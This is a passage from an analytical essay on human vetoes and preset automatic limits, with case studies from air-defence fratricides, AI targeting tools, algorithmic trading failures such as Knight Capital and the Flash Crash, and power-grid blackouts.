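FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode". The term referred to its communications equipment and did not mean that the battery fired by itself. The crew still had to decide whether to engage, so they were formally in the loop. But their training discouraged them from using the veto, and their screens showed no reason to use it.

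The second shoot-down, of a US Navy F/A-18 in April, is less well documented. The computer had apparently classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The AI Incident Database describes the battery as firing "upon approval", but the public findings of the Defense Science Board (2005) give neither the firing mode nor how many seconds the crew had, and its full report is classified. So it is uncertain whether anyone at that battery had a usable veto.

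In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the radar, believing it belonged to an enemy missile system. The pilot controlled the weapon and decided to fire, but was as badly informed as the Patriot crews.

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust its software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but the war in Iraq involved only nine missile engagements and some 41,000 friendly flights. If the computer had misidentified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Operators who trusted every alarm would have fired on those friendly aircraft too.

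IFF had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. But it found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak communication links even to its own headquarters. More control would have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado only if they had also had another source of information or permission to wait.

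The Patriot crews that fired on friendly aircraft thought they were shooting at missiles. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since almost everything in the sky was American or British. Because of the crews' mistake, a ban on firing at aircraft would not have saved the Tornado, but narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile might have.

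Captain Rogers of the Vincennes and the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado each had roughly a minute to make the final decision. The Vincennes's consoles showed the aircraft's correct altitude throughout, and a glance at them could have corrected Rogers's understanding of the situation. The Patriot crew had no such reading to check, so their best option would have been to hold fire for that minute.

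### Five minutes without an order to stop

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement when it mistook US Navy F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles. It fired at two of them within about a minute, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The first missile hit one jet, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

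The second missile followed too soon for a supervisor to prevent it. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The faulty ship in the earlier example would have fired all its interceptors in that time.

The Navy's redacted report found that the Gettysburg's commanding officer had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to The Washington Times (2025). The report called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", a much harsher judgment than Rogers received.

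### Volume and jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine's commanders have far more possible targets than any one person can review. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that analyses drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and allocate the weapons, but the piece warns that exhausted analysts may approve recommendations they can't properly assess.

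The volume of targets alone doesn't make rubber-stamping inevitable. If checking a target took five minutes, 12,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or about 25 analysts working 40 hours each. At half an hour per target, Ukraine would need 150 analysts. Those are large teams for an army short of people, but commanders can choose how many reviewers to assign. Nobody has published how many Avengers targets the reviewers reject, so the warning about rubber-stamping is plausible but untested there.

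More direct evidence comes from Gaza. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. If the reporting is accurate, those reviewers had a veto but stopped few of the errors.

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drones can destroy Russian drones without a person approving each intercept. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevented. This seems reasonable for an interceptor whose targets are uncrewed, as long as it can recognise friendly aircraft. The article does not compare casualties with and without required approval, so it supports the argument but does not prove it.

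Radio jamming can take away an operator's veto even when there is plenty of time to use it. Some Ukrainian drones navigate through jamming or guide themselves in the last part of an attack. If a jammer cuts the link 30 seconds before impact, the operator who chose the target can't call off the attack if a civilian car then pulls up beside it.

### A false report that people had time to check

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

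An analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Officials found the mistake when they looked at the report more closely, while armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air.

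The standard format probably made the error harder to catch. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. An officer could have read every word and approved the boarding in good faith without knowing that a chatbot had identified the cargo, whereas Petrov knew where his warning came from.

People did stop this operation, so it is also evidence for human review. But CNN's account rests on unnamed sources, the Pentagon did not comment, and it is unclear what made officials look again. A routine check that would work next time may have prompted them, or one officer may have been suspicious.

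On the first day of the same war, nobody caught the mistake before an American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, mostly children. American forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times describes reports that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people, though early suspicion had fallen on AI. It remained unclear whether anyone had verified the target.

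### Telling lack of time from bad information

One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether the same people, with the same screens and documents, would have decided differently with another ten minutes. The Tornado's attackers probably would have, because the aircraft would have changed course. The officers reading the report on the Chinese ship would not have, unless they asked where the report came from. A longer veto window could have prevented the first mistake, but the second called for a note on the report saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

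The Vincennes falls between these cases. With ten more minutes, someone might have noticed the aircraft's altitude, but the crew already had the correct reading and had stopped looking at it. The large screens needed to show altitude, as the inquiry recommended.

All of these wrong attacks began with false information. No decision-maker knew the truth but lacked the time to press a button. Time mattered because it gave people a chance to discover that the information was false, so speeding up an operator's reactions would have achieved little.

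More sources help only if they are independent. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised fire at the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, but thinks that software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. On the Vincennes, three other crew members also reported that the aircraft was descending, but they may have got the idea from hearing the first report.

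### Counting the attacks that people stop

Inquiries are rare when someone stops a mistaken attack on an airliner. To measure how much a veto helps, armed forces would need to record every occasion on which a person could have stopped an attack, including those when the attack went ahead.

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 attacks, 20 of them on wrong targets, and operators cancel 30. If 12 of the cancelled attacks were on wrong targets, the operators stopped 60% of the mistakes, along with 18 legitimate attacks. If only one was, they stopped 5% of the mistakes and 29 legitimate attacks. The number of overrides is 30 in both cases, so it can't be used to assess the operators' judgement without a record of what each target really was.

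The record would also need to include how many seconds each operator had and which sources they consulted. If operators with a minute caught most of the mistakes and those with ten seconds caught hardly any, the case for a longer window would be strong. If both groups missed the same mistakes, better information would matter more.

Part of the answer will remain unknown. After a cancelled attack, people may never find out what the target was, and an army may not discover that it has struck the wrong target. Wrongful shoot-downs are also too rare for wartime totals to show much. If the Patriot's risk to friendly aircraft stayed the same as it was in Iraq, there would be about a 14% chance of flying another 41,000 missions without a Patriot shooting one down.

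Exercises can provide some of the missing evidence because the organisers know what every target is. Fogarty's inquiry suggested flying some target drones like airliners, close to simulated attackers, during live missile exercises. Crews could face the same mix of targets with different amounts of time, or with and without an independent source of information. This would measure how well they choose under known conditions, but not under the fear and noise of real battle.

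Machine records are more reliable than memory. Crowe first told the public that Flight 655 was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The tapes later showed that it was climbing inside the corridor, but they could not show what Rogers had called up on his own display.

Armed forces mostly publish information about accidents, and it is often incomplete. The released Vincennes report omits most of the rules of engagement, and the Gettysburg report came out redacted about a year after the event. After the Tornado shoot-down, US Central Command announced that it had found no negligence and that the crew had followed the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Aviation Week noted at the time that the command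 had not yet announced its findings on the F/A-18.

According to Fogarty's report, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the shoot-down, and only two of those aircraft were airliners. The report doesn't record how often a commander prepared to fire and then held back. Armed forces do not appear to publish such figures regularly. The register of failures and near misses in the Senate committee's draft could begin to supply them if it also covers attacks that a person rightly stopped.

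## Do preset limits hold in automated trading?

Stock exchanges and trading firms depend heavily on preset limits. Exchanges time-stamp every order, and regulators can demand the data after an accident, whereas armed forces rarely publish records of this kind.

A large trading firm uses all three modes of supervision. Someone approves a trading program before it runs and may have to confirm an unusually large order. Risk managers watch the firm's positions during the day and can disconnect it from the market. But people are out of the loop for any single fast order.

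### Price spikes too short for a human response

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 price jumps in American shares between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, in at least ten steps in the same direction. They argued that at this speed the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which trading programs react to one another and people can't take part.

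Other researchers dispute the cause. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) examined 5,140 jumps from four volatile months and traced about 68% of them to intermarket sweep orders. Such an order takes the best price at each exchange and can then continue through worse prices at one exchange, even if better offers remain elsewhere. American rules allowed this because they protected only the best price at each exchange.

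Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, also doubted that fast trading programs were mainly responsible. In about 60% of the 5,529 jumps they found in 2007 and 2008, a single large order had moved the quoted price by at least 0.5%. Either a person or a program could have sent such an order, so this doesn't show that people caused the jumps. Their data recorded times only to the second, which is too coarse to show exactly what happened within a jump.

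More recent data suggest that jumps happen when too few traders are offering to buy or sell. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded shares in each of two years and found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before a jump. They think traders had cancelled offers, leaving gaps between the remaining prices, so the next order moved the price sharply, though they don't rule out other causes. They counted 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase is weak evidence of a trend because a third of the 2021 total came on one day, during a rush to buy American Airlines and a few other shares.

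The cause of these jumps affects which limit would help. A firm can block an oversized order before sending it. But if the jump comes from many programs reacting to one another, each order may look normal to the firm that sends it, and only the exchange can see the problem.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 900 points in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss in the next fifteen. The staffs of the American futures and share market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The timeline below, in New York time, draws on two summaries of that account, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

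| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund manager's program began selling E-Mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | Fast trading firms absorbed much of the selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Those firms sold aggressively, and the program sold faster as volume rose |
| 2:44 to 2:45:28 | Fast traders passed contracts back and forth, with few other buyers |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange, CME, automatically paused E-Mini trading |
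| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and prices steadied and then rose |
| From 2:45 | Buyers disappeared from many individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a cent |
| 2:51 | The program stopped selling, by then in a rising market |

The preset limit in the fund manager's program was on the wrong quantity. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts among themselves until volume reached 150,000, the program would try to sell 13,500, even though no new investor had arrived to buy them.

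The data company Nanex rejected this explanation. Golub and colleagues report that Nanex found the program had waited for buyers instead of pushing the price down, and had done most of its selling after the market reached its low. It blamed overloaded data systems and delayed prices.

CME's "stop logic" triggered the pause. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and set off a chain of sales. The stop logic pauses trading when it calculates that such a chain is about to push the price too far.

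CME Group (2010) claimed that the pause ultimately led to the recovery by letting traders enter, change and cancel orders. CME has an interest in that conclusion, but slides by the regulators' staff, which SEC (2010) published, also date the rebound from the stop logic pause. The fund manager's program kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause, so the end of its selling did not start the recovery.

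Still, the timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. Low prices may have been about to bring buyers back anyway, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the pause. Many individual shares also kept falling after futures had steadied, so the halt in one market did not immediately stabilize the others.

No person ordered the pause, so it isn't evidence for a human veto either. It lasted five seconds, which is less than the average driver needs to regain control of a car. A few traders may have used the time to place an order, but hardly anyone could have worked out why the market was falling.

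### Knight Capital and the wrong fix

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of American share trading, had people who could stop its system and 45 minutes in which to do it. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out how the failure built up:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had completed a customer's order, and didn't test the old function again.
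3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
5. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began buying and selling shares for customers, with nothing to tell it that their orders were complete.

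A fault at Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up as soon as the market opened. But the position was in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen gave no alerts, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

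Knight's staff had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but they lacked the knowledge to use it well. They could have disconnected the whole order router, which carried about 1% of American share trading, and looked for the fault afterwards. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to accept that interruption.

A preset limit could have stopped the trading without waiting for staff to decide. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit within the first second.

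### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The law already required such a limit. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and it began to apply in July 2011, a year before the accident. Brokers with direct access to a market must have controls that stop orders before they reach it if they:

- exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the whole firm
- have a price or size outside set bounds
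- appear to be duplicates.

The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight's price limit kept most orders within 9.5% of the market price. It did little to stop a program that bought excessive quantities at ordinary prices, and it didn't cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. An earlier fault, in October 2011, had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system responsible but didn't check whether others could fail in similar ways. SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

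Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders on every exchange. Firms must also be able to tell which program, trader or client is behind each order, and their monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. That information would have been useful to Knight's staff. But cancelling outstanding orders doesn't reverse completed trades or prevent a faulty program from sending new orders, so a firm also needs a way to disconnect the program.

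### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Britain kept similar rules after it left the EU. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered that figure in the field for the number of units. The system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, more than 7,000 times the intended amount. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next.

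| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pop-up with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible at once | The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden |
| Blocks that traders can't override | Stopped $248 billion |
| Final confirmation showing a total of $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | Stopped $7 billion |
| Checks while the algorithm was selling | Suspended orders worth $163 billion |
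| The trader's own cancellation, 14 minutes after the order | Stopped the rest, after sales of $1.4 billion |

The warnings failed as a form of human approval. Reading all 711 at two seconds each would have taken nearly 24 minutes. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, reports that 65 of the messages were unavoidable blocks. The trader could dismiss the other 646 without scrolling down to them. The trader also approved the final confirmation, which showed a single total that was much easier to read.

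The automatic blocks did better, but Citigroup had set some of them badly. One limit allowed up to $2 billion for each company's shares. The mistaken order averaged about $1.3 billion per company, so many of its parts would have passed. Citigroup later cut this limit to $250 million. Its New York desk already had a limit on an order's total value, which would have stopped the whole sale, but the London desk had none.

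The people who were supposed to watch the algorithm missed the mistake. One team was away and had handed over to another, which failed to act on 284 alerts. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and its email about the other eight went out 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

The algorithm's slow pace probably protected Citigroup more than the trader's vigilance did. It was designed to spread its sales over the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received when the trader noticed. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the sale starting, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it nearly £62 million.

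### How a price band triggers

A firm's own checks can't protect the market from another firm that has set its checks badly, so exchanges also limit price movements. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that after the Flash Crash, the SEC first approved a five-minute halt in any covered share that moved 10% within five minutes. The halt came only after someone had traded at the extreme price. From 2013, price bands replaced it and blocked such trades before they happened.

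For most large American companies, the bands are 5% above and below a reference price, which is roughly the average over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. If selling pushes the lowest offer down to $38, trading continues as long as buyers take all the shares offered at that price, or sellers withdraw them, within 15 seconds. Otherwise trading stops on every exchange for at least five minutes.

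Five minutes is about as long as Petrov had, and it is enough time for someone to look for news or discover a mistaken order. The bands therefore give people back some time for judgement, though the timing is automatic.

The bands stop a fall only if it is fast enough. If the $40 share drops steadily by 40 cents a minute, it will be at $32 after 20 minutes. By then the five-minute average will be about $33 and the lower band about $31.35, so the share will have lost a fifth of its value without a halt. Small jumps also stay within the bands. In the 2007 and 2008 data that Braun and colleagues studied, fewer than 2% of the jumps exceeded 5%.

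Market-wide halts cover broader, slower falls. If the S&P 500 drops 7% below the previous day's close, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. The 7% halt was triggered on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

### Over 1,200 halts in one day

The price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a fall in Chinese shares. Exchanges halted trading more than 1,200 times in about 470 shares and funds. The S&P 500 didn't fall by the 7% needed to trigger a market-wide halt.

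Most of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of what it holds. That morning some of those shares had not opened or were halted themselves, so traders couldn't work out what the funds were worth and stopped bidding for them. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of the shares they held. A halt gave buyers time to return, but if too few did, the price soon reached the new band and trading stopped again.

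Each band worked as intended, but together they removed prices that traders needed to value other shares and funds. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a halted share so that the first price after a halt would be less likely to cause another halt.

### When the limit is an order to sell

Some preset limits protect one party by adding to other traders' losses. On cryptocurrency exchanges, traders can control positions much larger than their deposits. Suppose a trader deposits $10,000 to control $100,000 of bitcoin, and the exchange closes the position when only $1,000 of the deposit is left. If the price falls 9%, the exchange sells the bitcoin without asking the trader, and the sale can push the price down to the next trader's limit.

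This happened on a large scale on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened China with a new 100% tariff. The data firm CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours, and the total may be higher because exchanges don't report every one. Cryptocurrency exchanges had no shared trading halt to interrupt the chain. Some also closed the positions of traders who were making money, because the losing side could no longer pay them.

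The limits mostly protected the exchanges from unpaid debts, as intended. They also turned a fall in price into more selling, much as stop-loss orders can. It is hard to say how much of the fall they caused, since the tariff threat alone would have lowered prices. A market with limits of this kind also needs a limit on how fast they can operate together, and the exchanges would have to agree on it.

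### What regulators want now

European regulators have been tightening the existing system rather than replacing it. EU countries had until 29 September 2025 to adopt an amendment that requires exchanges to publish the circumstances in which they halt trading and the principles behind their main settings. Britain's FCA reviewed algorithmic trading firms in August 2025 and found that controls had improved from earlier years, but that testing had gaps and some compliance staff lacked technical knowledge. The PRA recorded that Citigroup planned to fix its remaining faults by the end of 2025.

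Trading hours in the United States are expanding beyond the regular session, 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., for which the price bands were designed. In February 2025 the SEC approved a plan by the exchange NYSE Arca to trade 22 hours a day. Henrichs and colleagues found that many sudden jumps happen just after 4 p.m., when there are fewer orders to absorb a large sale.

### Do halts calm a market or hurry it?

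China's experience in January 2016 suggests that traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins. Its new rules halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reopened after the first halt and fell to the second limit within minutes. Regulators suspended the rules that night, after four trading days. But investors also feared for the economy, so they might have kept selling even if there had been no limits.

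To separate the two effects, researchers need records of every order and cancellation near a limit, including each trader's identity. American regulators already collect such data. The bands double in width at 3:35 p.m., which allows a useful comparison. A large company's share that is 4% below its reference price is one percentage point from the band at 3:34 and six points from it at 3:36. If the prospect of a halt speeds up selling, sellers should trade faster and buyers should cancel more orders at 3:34 than at 3:36. Trading also changes as the close approaches, so researchers would have to compare these shares with others that had hardly fallen.

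A randomized trial would be more convincing. Exchanges could give half of a group of similar shares a 5% band and the rest a 7% band for a year. Researchers would compare how quickly losses in each group grew from 4% to 5%. If they grew faster among the shares with the 5% band, the approaching halt would be the likely reason. To see whether halts calm trading, researchers would also compare prices and the number of buyers ten minutes after each share first fell by 5%.

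The trial would need to include many separate days of heavy selling, and a calm year might not have enough of them. The number of halts would be a poor guide to how long the trial should last. More than 1,200 halts occurred on one day in 2015, but they had largely the same cause, so they would count as little more than one event.

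## Do preset limits hold in power grids?

A power grid can't be paused the way an exchange can halt trading for five minutes, because generators have to produce about as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. A large mismatch can become dangerous within seconds, so engineers leave the fastest decisions to preset limits.

### Who acts at each speed

When lightning strikes a power line or a branch touches it, the short circuit can damage equipment almost immediately. A protective relay, which measures current and voltage, has to signal a breaker to disconnect the line. In a July 2024 disturbance in Virginia, this took 42 to 66 milliseconds for each of six faults, according to Power Magazine. Slower controls then restore the balance between supply and demand.

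| Layer | Time to act | What people do | Mode of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays and breakers | Tens of milliseconds | Choose thresholds and delays beforehand | Out of the loop |
| Controllers at each generator | Seconds | Choose how strongly each one responds | Out of the loop for each adjustment |
| Central automatic control, which sends new targets to power stations | Seconds to minutes | Watch it and can suspend it | On the loop |
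| Control-room operators | Minutes | Choose and order actions, or approve what software proposes | In the loop when software proposes the action |

The fast layers of control give the slower ones time to act. After a relay isolates a damaged line, operators may have several minutes to reroute power before another line overheats. They may have less time and a bigger problem if the relay isolates the wrong line.

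### Why nobody can choose whom to cut off

The large generators on a European grid turn in step, at a speed that gives 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). If one power station fails, the others make up the shortage from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. At first it falls at a rate, in hertz per second, of

power lost × nominal frequency / (2 × inertia constant × system capacity)

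The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply the system's full capacity. Suppose a system with a capacity of 30,000 megawatts (MW) and an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 3,000 MW of generation, or 10%. If nothing responds, the frequency falls from 50 Hz at 0.1 × 50 / (2 × 4) = 0.625 Hz a second and reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. With half the inertia, it reaches 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds.

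Normally, controllers at other generators raise the generators' output in time to stop the fall in frequency. If they can't, automatic load shedding disconnects blocks of customers when the frequency drops to preset levels. If relays cut off 1,500 MW of demand at 49 Hz and another 1,500 MW at 48.8 Hz, the first cut halves the shortage and the second ends it. This takes about 2.2 seconds from the power station's failure, plus a fraction of a second for the relays and breakers to work.

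With no other response, the frequency would fall to 47.5 Hz in four seconds, so an operator who took 8 seconds to respond would be far too late. Around 47.5 Hz, many European generators disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. Engineers therefore choose months beforehand which customers to disconnect, and they try to spare hospitals. This pre-authorised response can go out of date, because a clinic may open on a listed street after the list is made.

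### An hour for people, then seven minutes for relays

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost its control-room alarms at about 2:14 p.m. At 3:05, according to BTW Media, a FirstEnergy high-voltage line failed after touching a tree, the first of its lines to do so. More lines failed over the next hour, and the power each had carried shifted to the remaining lines.

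FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to disconnect customers around Cleveland, and the official US-Canadian task force concluded that doing so could have prevented the wider blackout. They also had far more time than Petrov. But the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* quotes the task force as finding that the company "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system". The operators lost situation awareness mainly because their information had stopped arriving, so being more alert would have helped only if it had led them to look for information elsewhere.

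The blackout had causes beyond the alarm software. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, attributed it to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, including the failure to keep trees clear of the lines.

At 4:06 p.m. the failures began to spread too fast for anyone to stop. Within seven minutes the blackout had reached much of the north-eastern United States and Canada, and 263 power plants had shut down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

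Some relays spread the failure because they could not distinguish overloaded lines from damaged ones. A common type divides voltage by current and trips if the result is too low, which usually means a short circuit. If the voltage drops by 10% and the current doubles, the result falls to 45% of normal. A relay set to trip at 50% will then disconnect an undamaged line while it is heavily loaded, and neighbouring lines will have to carry its power.

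Each disconnection protected some equipment, which made it easier to restart the grid afterwards, but nobody had chosen the combined result. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to replace voluntary reliability rules with mandatory ones. American rules now also require many transmission relays to tolerate heavy overloads. This preset limit preserves the operators' veto and lengthens the veto window, giving them time to reduce the load on a line before it trips.

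### A counter inside the wind turbines

On 28 September 2016, storms with tornadoes struck South Australia. The state's treasurer told parliament that five transmission line faults in 88 seconds had caused six voltage disturbances (South Australian Hansard, 2016). Wind turbines are designed to stay connected during a brief voltage dip, or "ride through" it. But software in many of these turbines disconnected them or cut their output after a set number of dips in a short time.

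Nine wind farms reduced or stopped production, according to SBS's *SA's blackout*. Power surged in from neighbouring Victoria to replace the lost output, and the connecting line tripped to prevent damage. South Australia was then so short of power that the grid's frequency fell by roughly 6 Hz a second, or from 49 to 47 Hz in a third of a second. Load shedding could not disconnect enough customers in that time, and the whole state lost power.

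The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid, had not known about the counters because its computer models did not include them. AEMO concluded that the state could have avoided the blackout if the wind farms had kept running. Nobody in the control room knew the limit existed, so no operator could have corrected the problem during those 88 seconds.

The wind-farm owner AGL replied that its turbines had met their design, performance standards and licence conditions, and that every active one had ridden through at least three faults. AGL had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the weakness was in the standards, which did not adequately cover repeated voltage dips. Enforcing them more strictly would then not have prevented the blackout.

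The problem extended beyond wind power. AEMO's head, Dr Marxsen, compared the event with earlier disturbances in the state that involved coal and gas plants, and with a near miss at gas generators in March 2017. South Australian Hansard (2017) quotes him as saying that the common element was generators failing to ride through voltage disturbances "because of complex software control systems".

Changing the settings was quick once people knew about them. By the time AEMO published an update in October 2016, several wind farms had already raised the number of disturbances their turbines would tolerate. The wider rules took longer to examine. AEMC, which makes Australia's electricity rules, published its *South Australian black system review* in 2019, more than three years after the blackout.

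### The same mistake in data centres

Relays quickly cleared the faults in Virginia on 10 July 2024, but the faults still caused about 1,500 MW of demand to disconnect from the grid. The voltage had dipped to between 25% and 40% of normal, and some 60 data centres switched to their own backup power. Power Magazine reports that the customers' own protection and controls, not the utility's, disconnected all of that demand.

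About 1,260 MW of the lasting loss came at the third dip. NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) refers to a "3 strikes you're out" approach to protection in data centres. This resembles the counter in South Australia's wind turbines eight years before this disturbance, except that data centres use power rather than generate it.

When demand is too low, frequency and voltage rise. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, just above the American standard of 60 Hz, and took four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators switched off equipment that was raising it. They had time to do this partly because the eastern North American grid is so large that losing 1,500 MW of demand hardly changes its frequency.

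The data centres stayed off the grid for hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* explains that after several faults in quick succession, staff at many sites have to switch back to grid power by hand. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* reports that grid planners had long prepared for a sudden loss of generation, but not for losing this much demand at once.

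Data-centre owners have good reason to choose sensitive settings, because a few hours on backup power costs them little compared with damaged computers or lost work. But if every owner does the same, it harms the grid, so limits that owners set for themselves will tend to be too cautious for the system as a whole.

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a single line fault in the same utility's area sent about 3,800 MW of load to backup power (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). It was the largest such event yet for PJM, the regional grid operator, and two and a half times the size of the one in 2024. Operators brought the balance of supply and demand back within its permitted range in nine minutes, and the standards allow 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, told PJM's news service that relays had cleared the fault normally and that the data centres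 were "disconnecting too early".

### A defence against the wrong failure in Iberia

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal was the first on the European grid to come from a cascade of excessive voltage. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single root cause. The sequence below draws on that report and on Power Magazine's detailed account of it, *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

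| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage oscillated in two episodes, and operators damped them by reconnecting lines and cutting exports |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage began to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnected across several provinces |
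| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Relays cut the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected |

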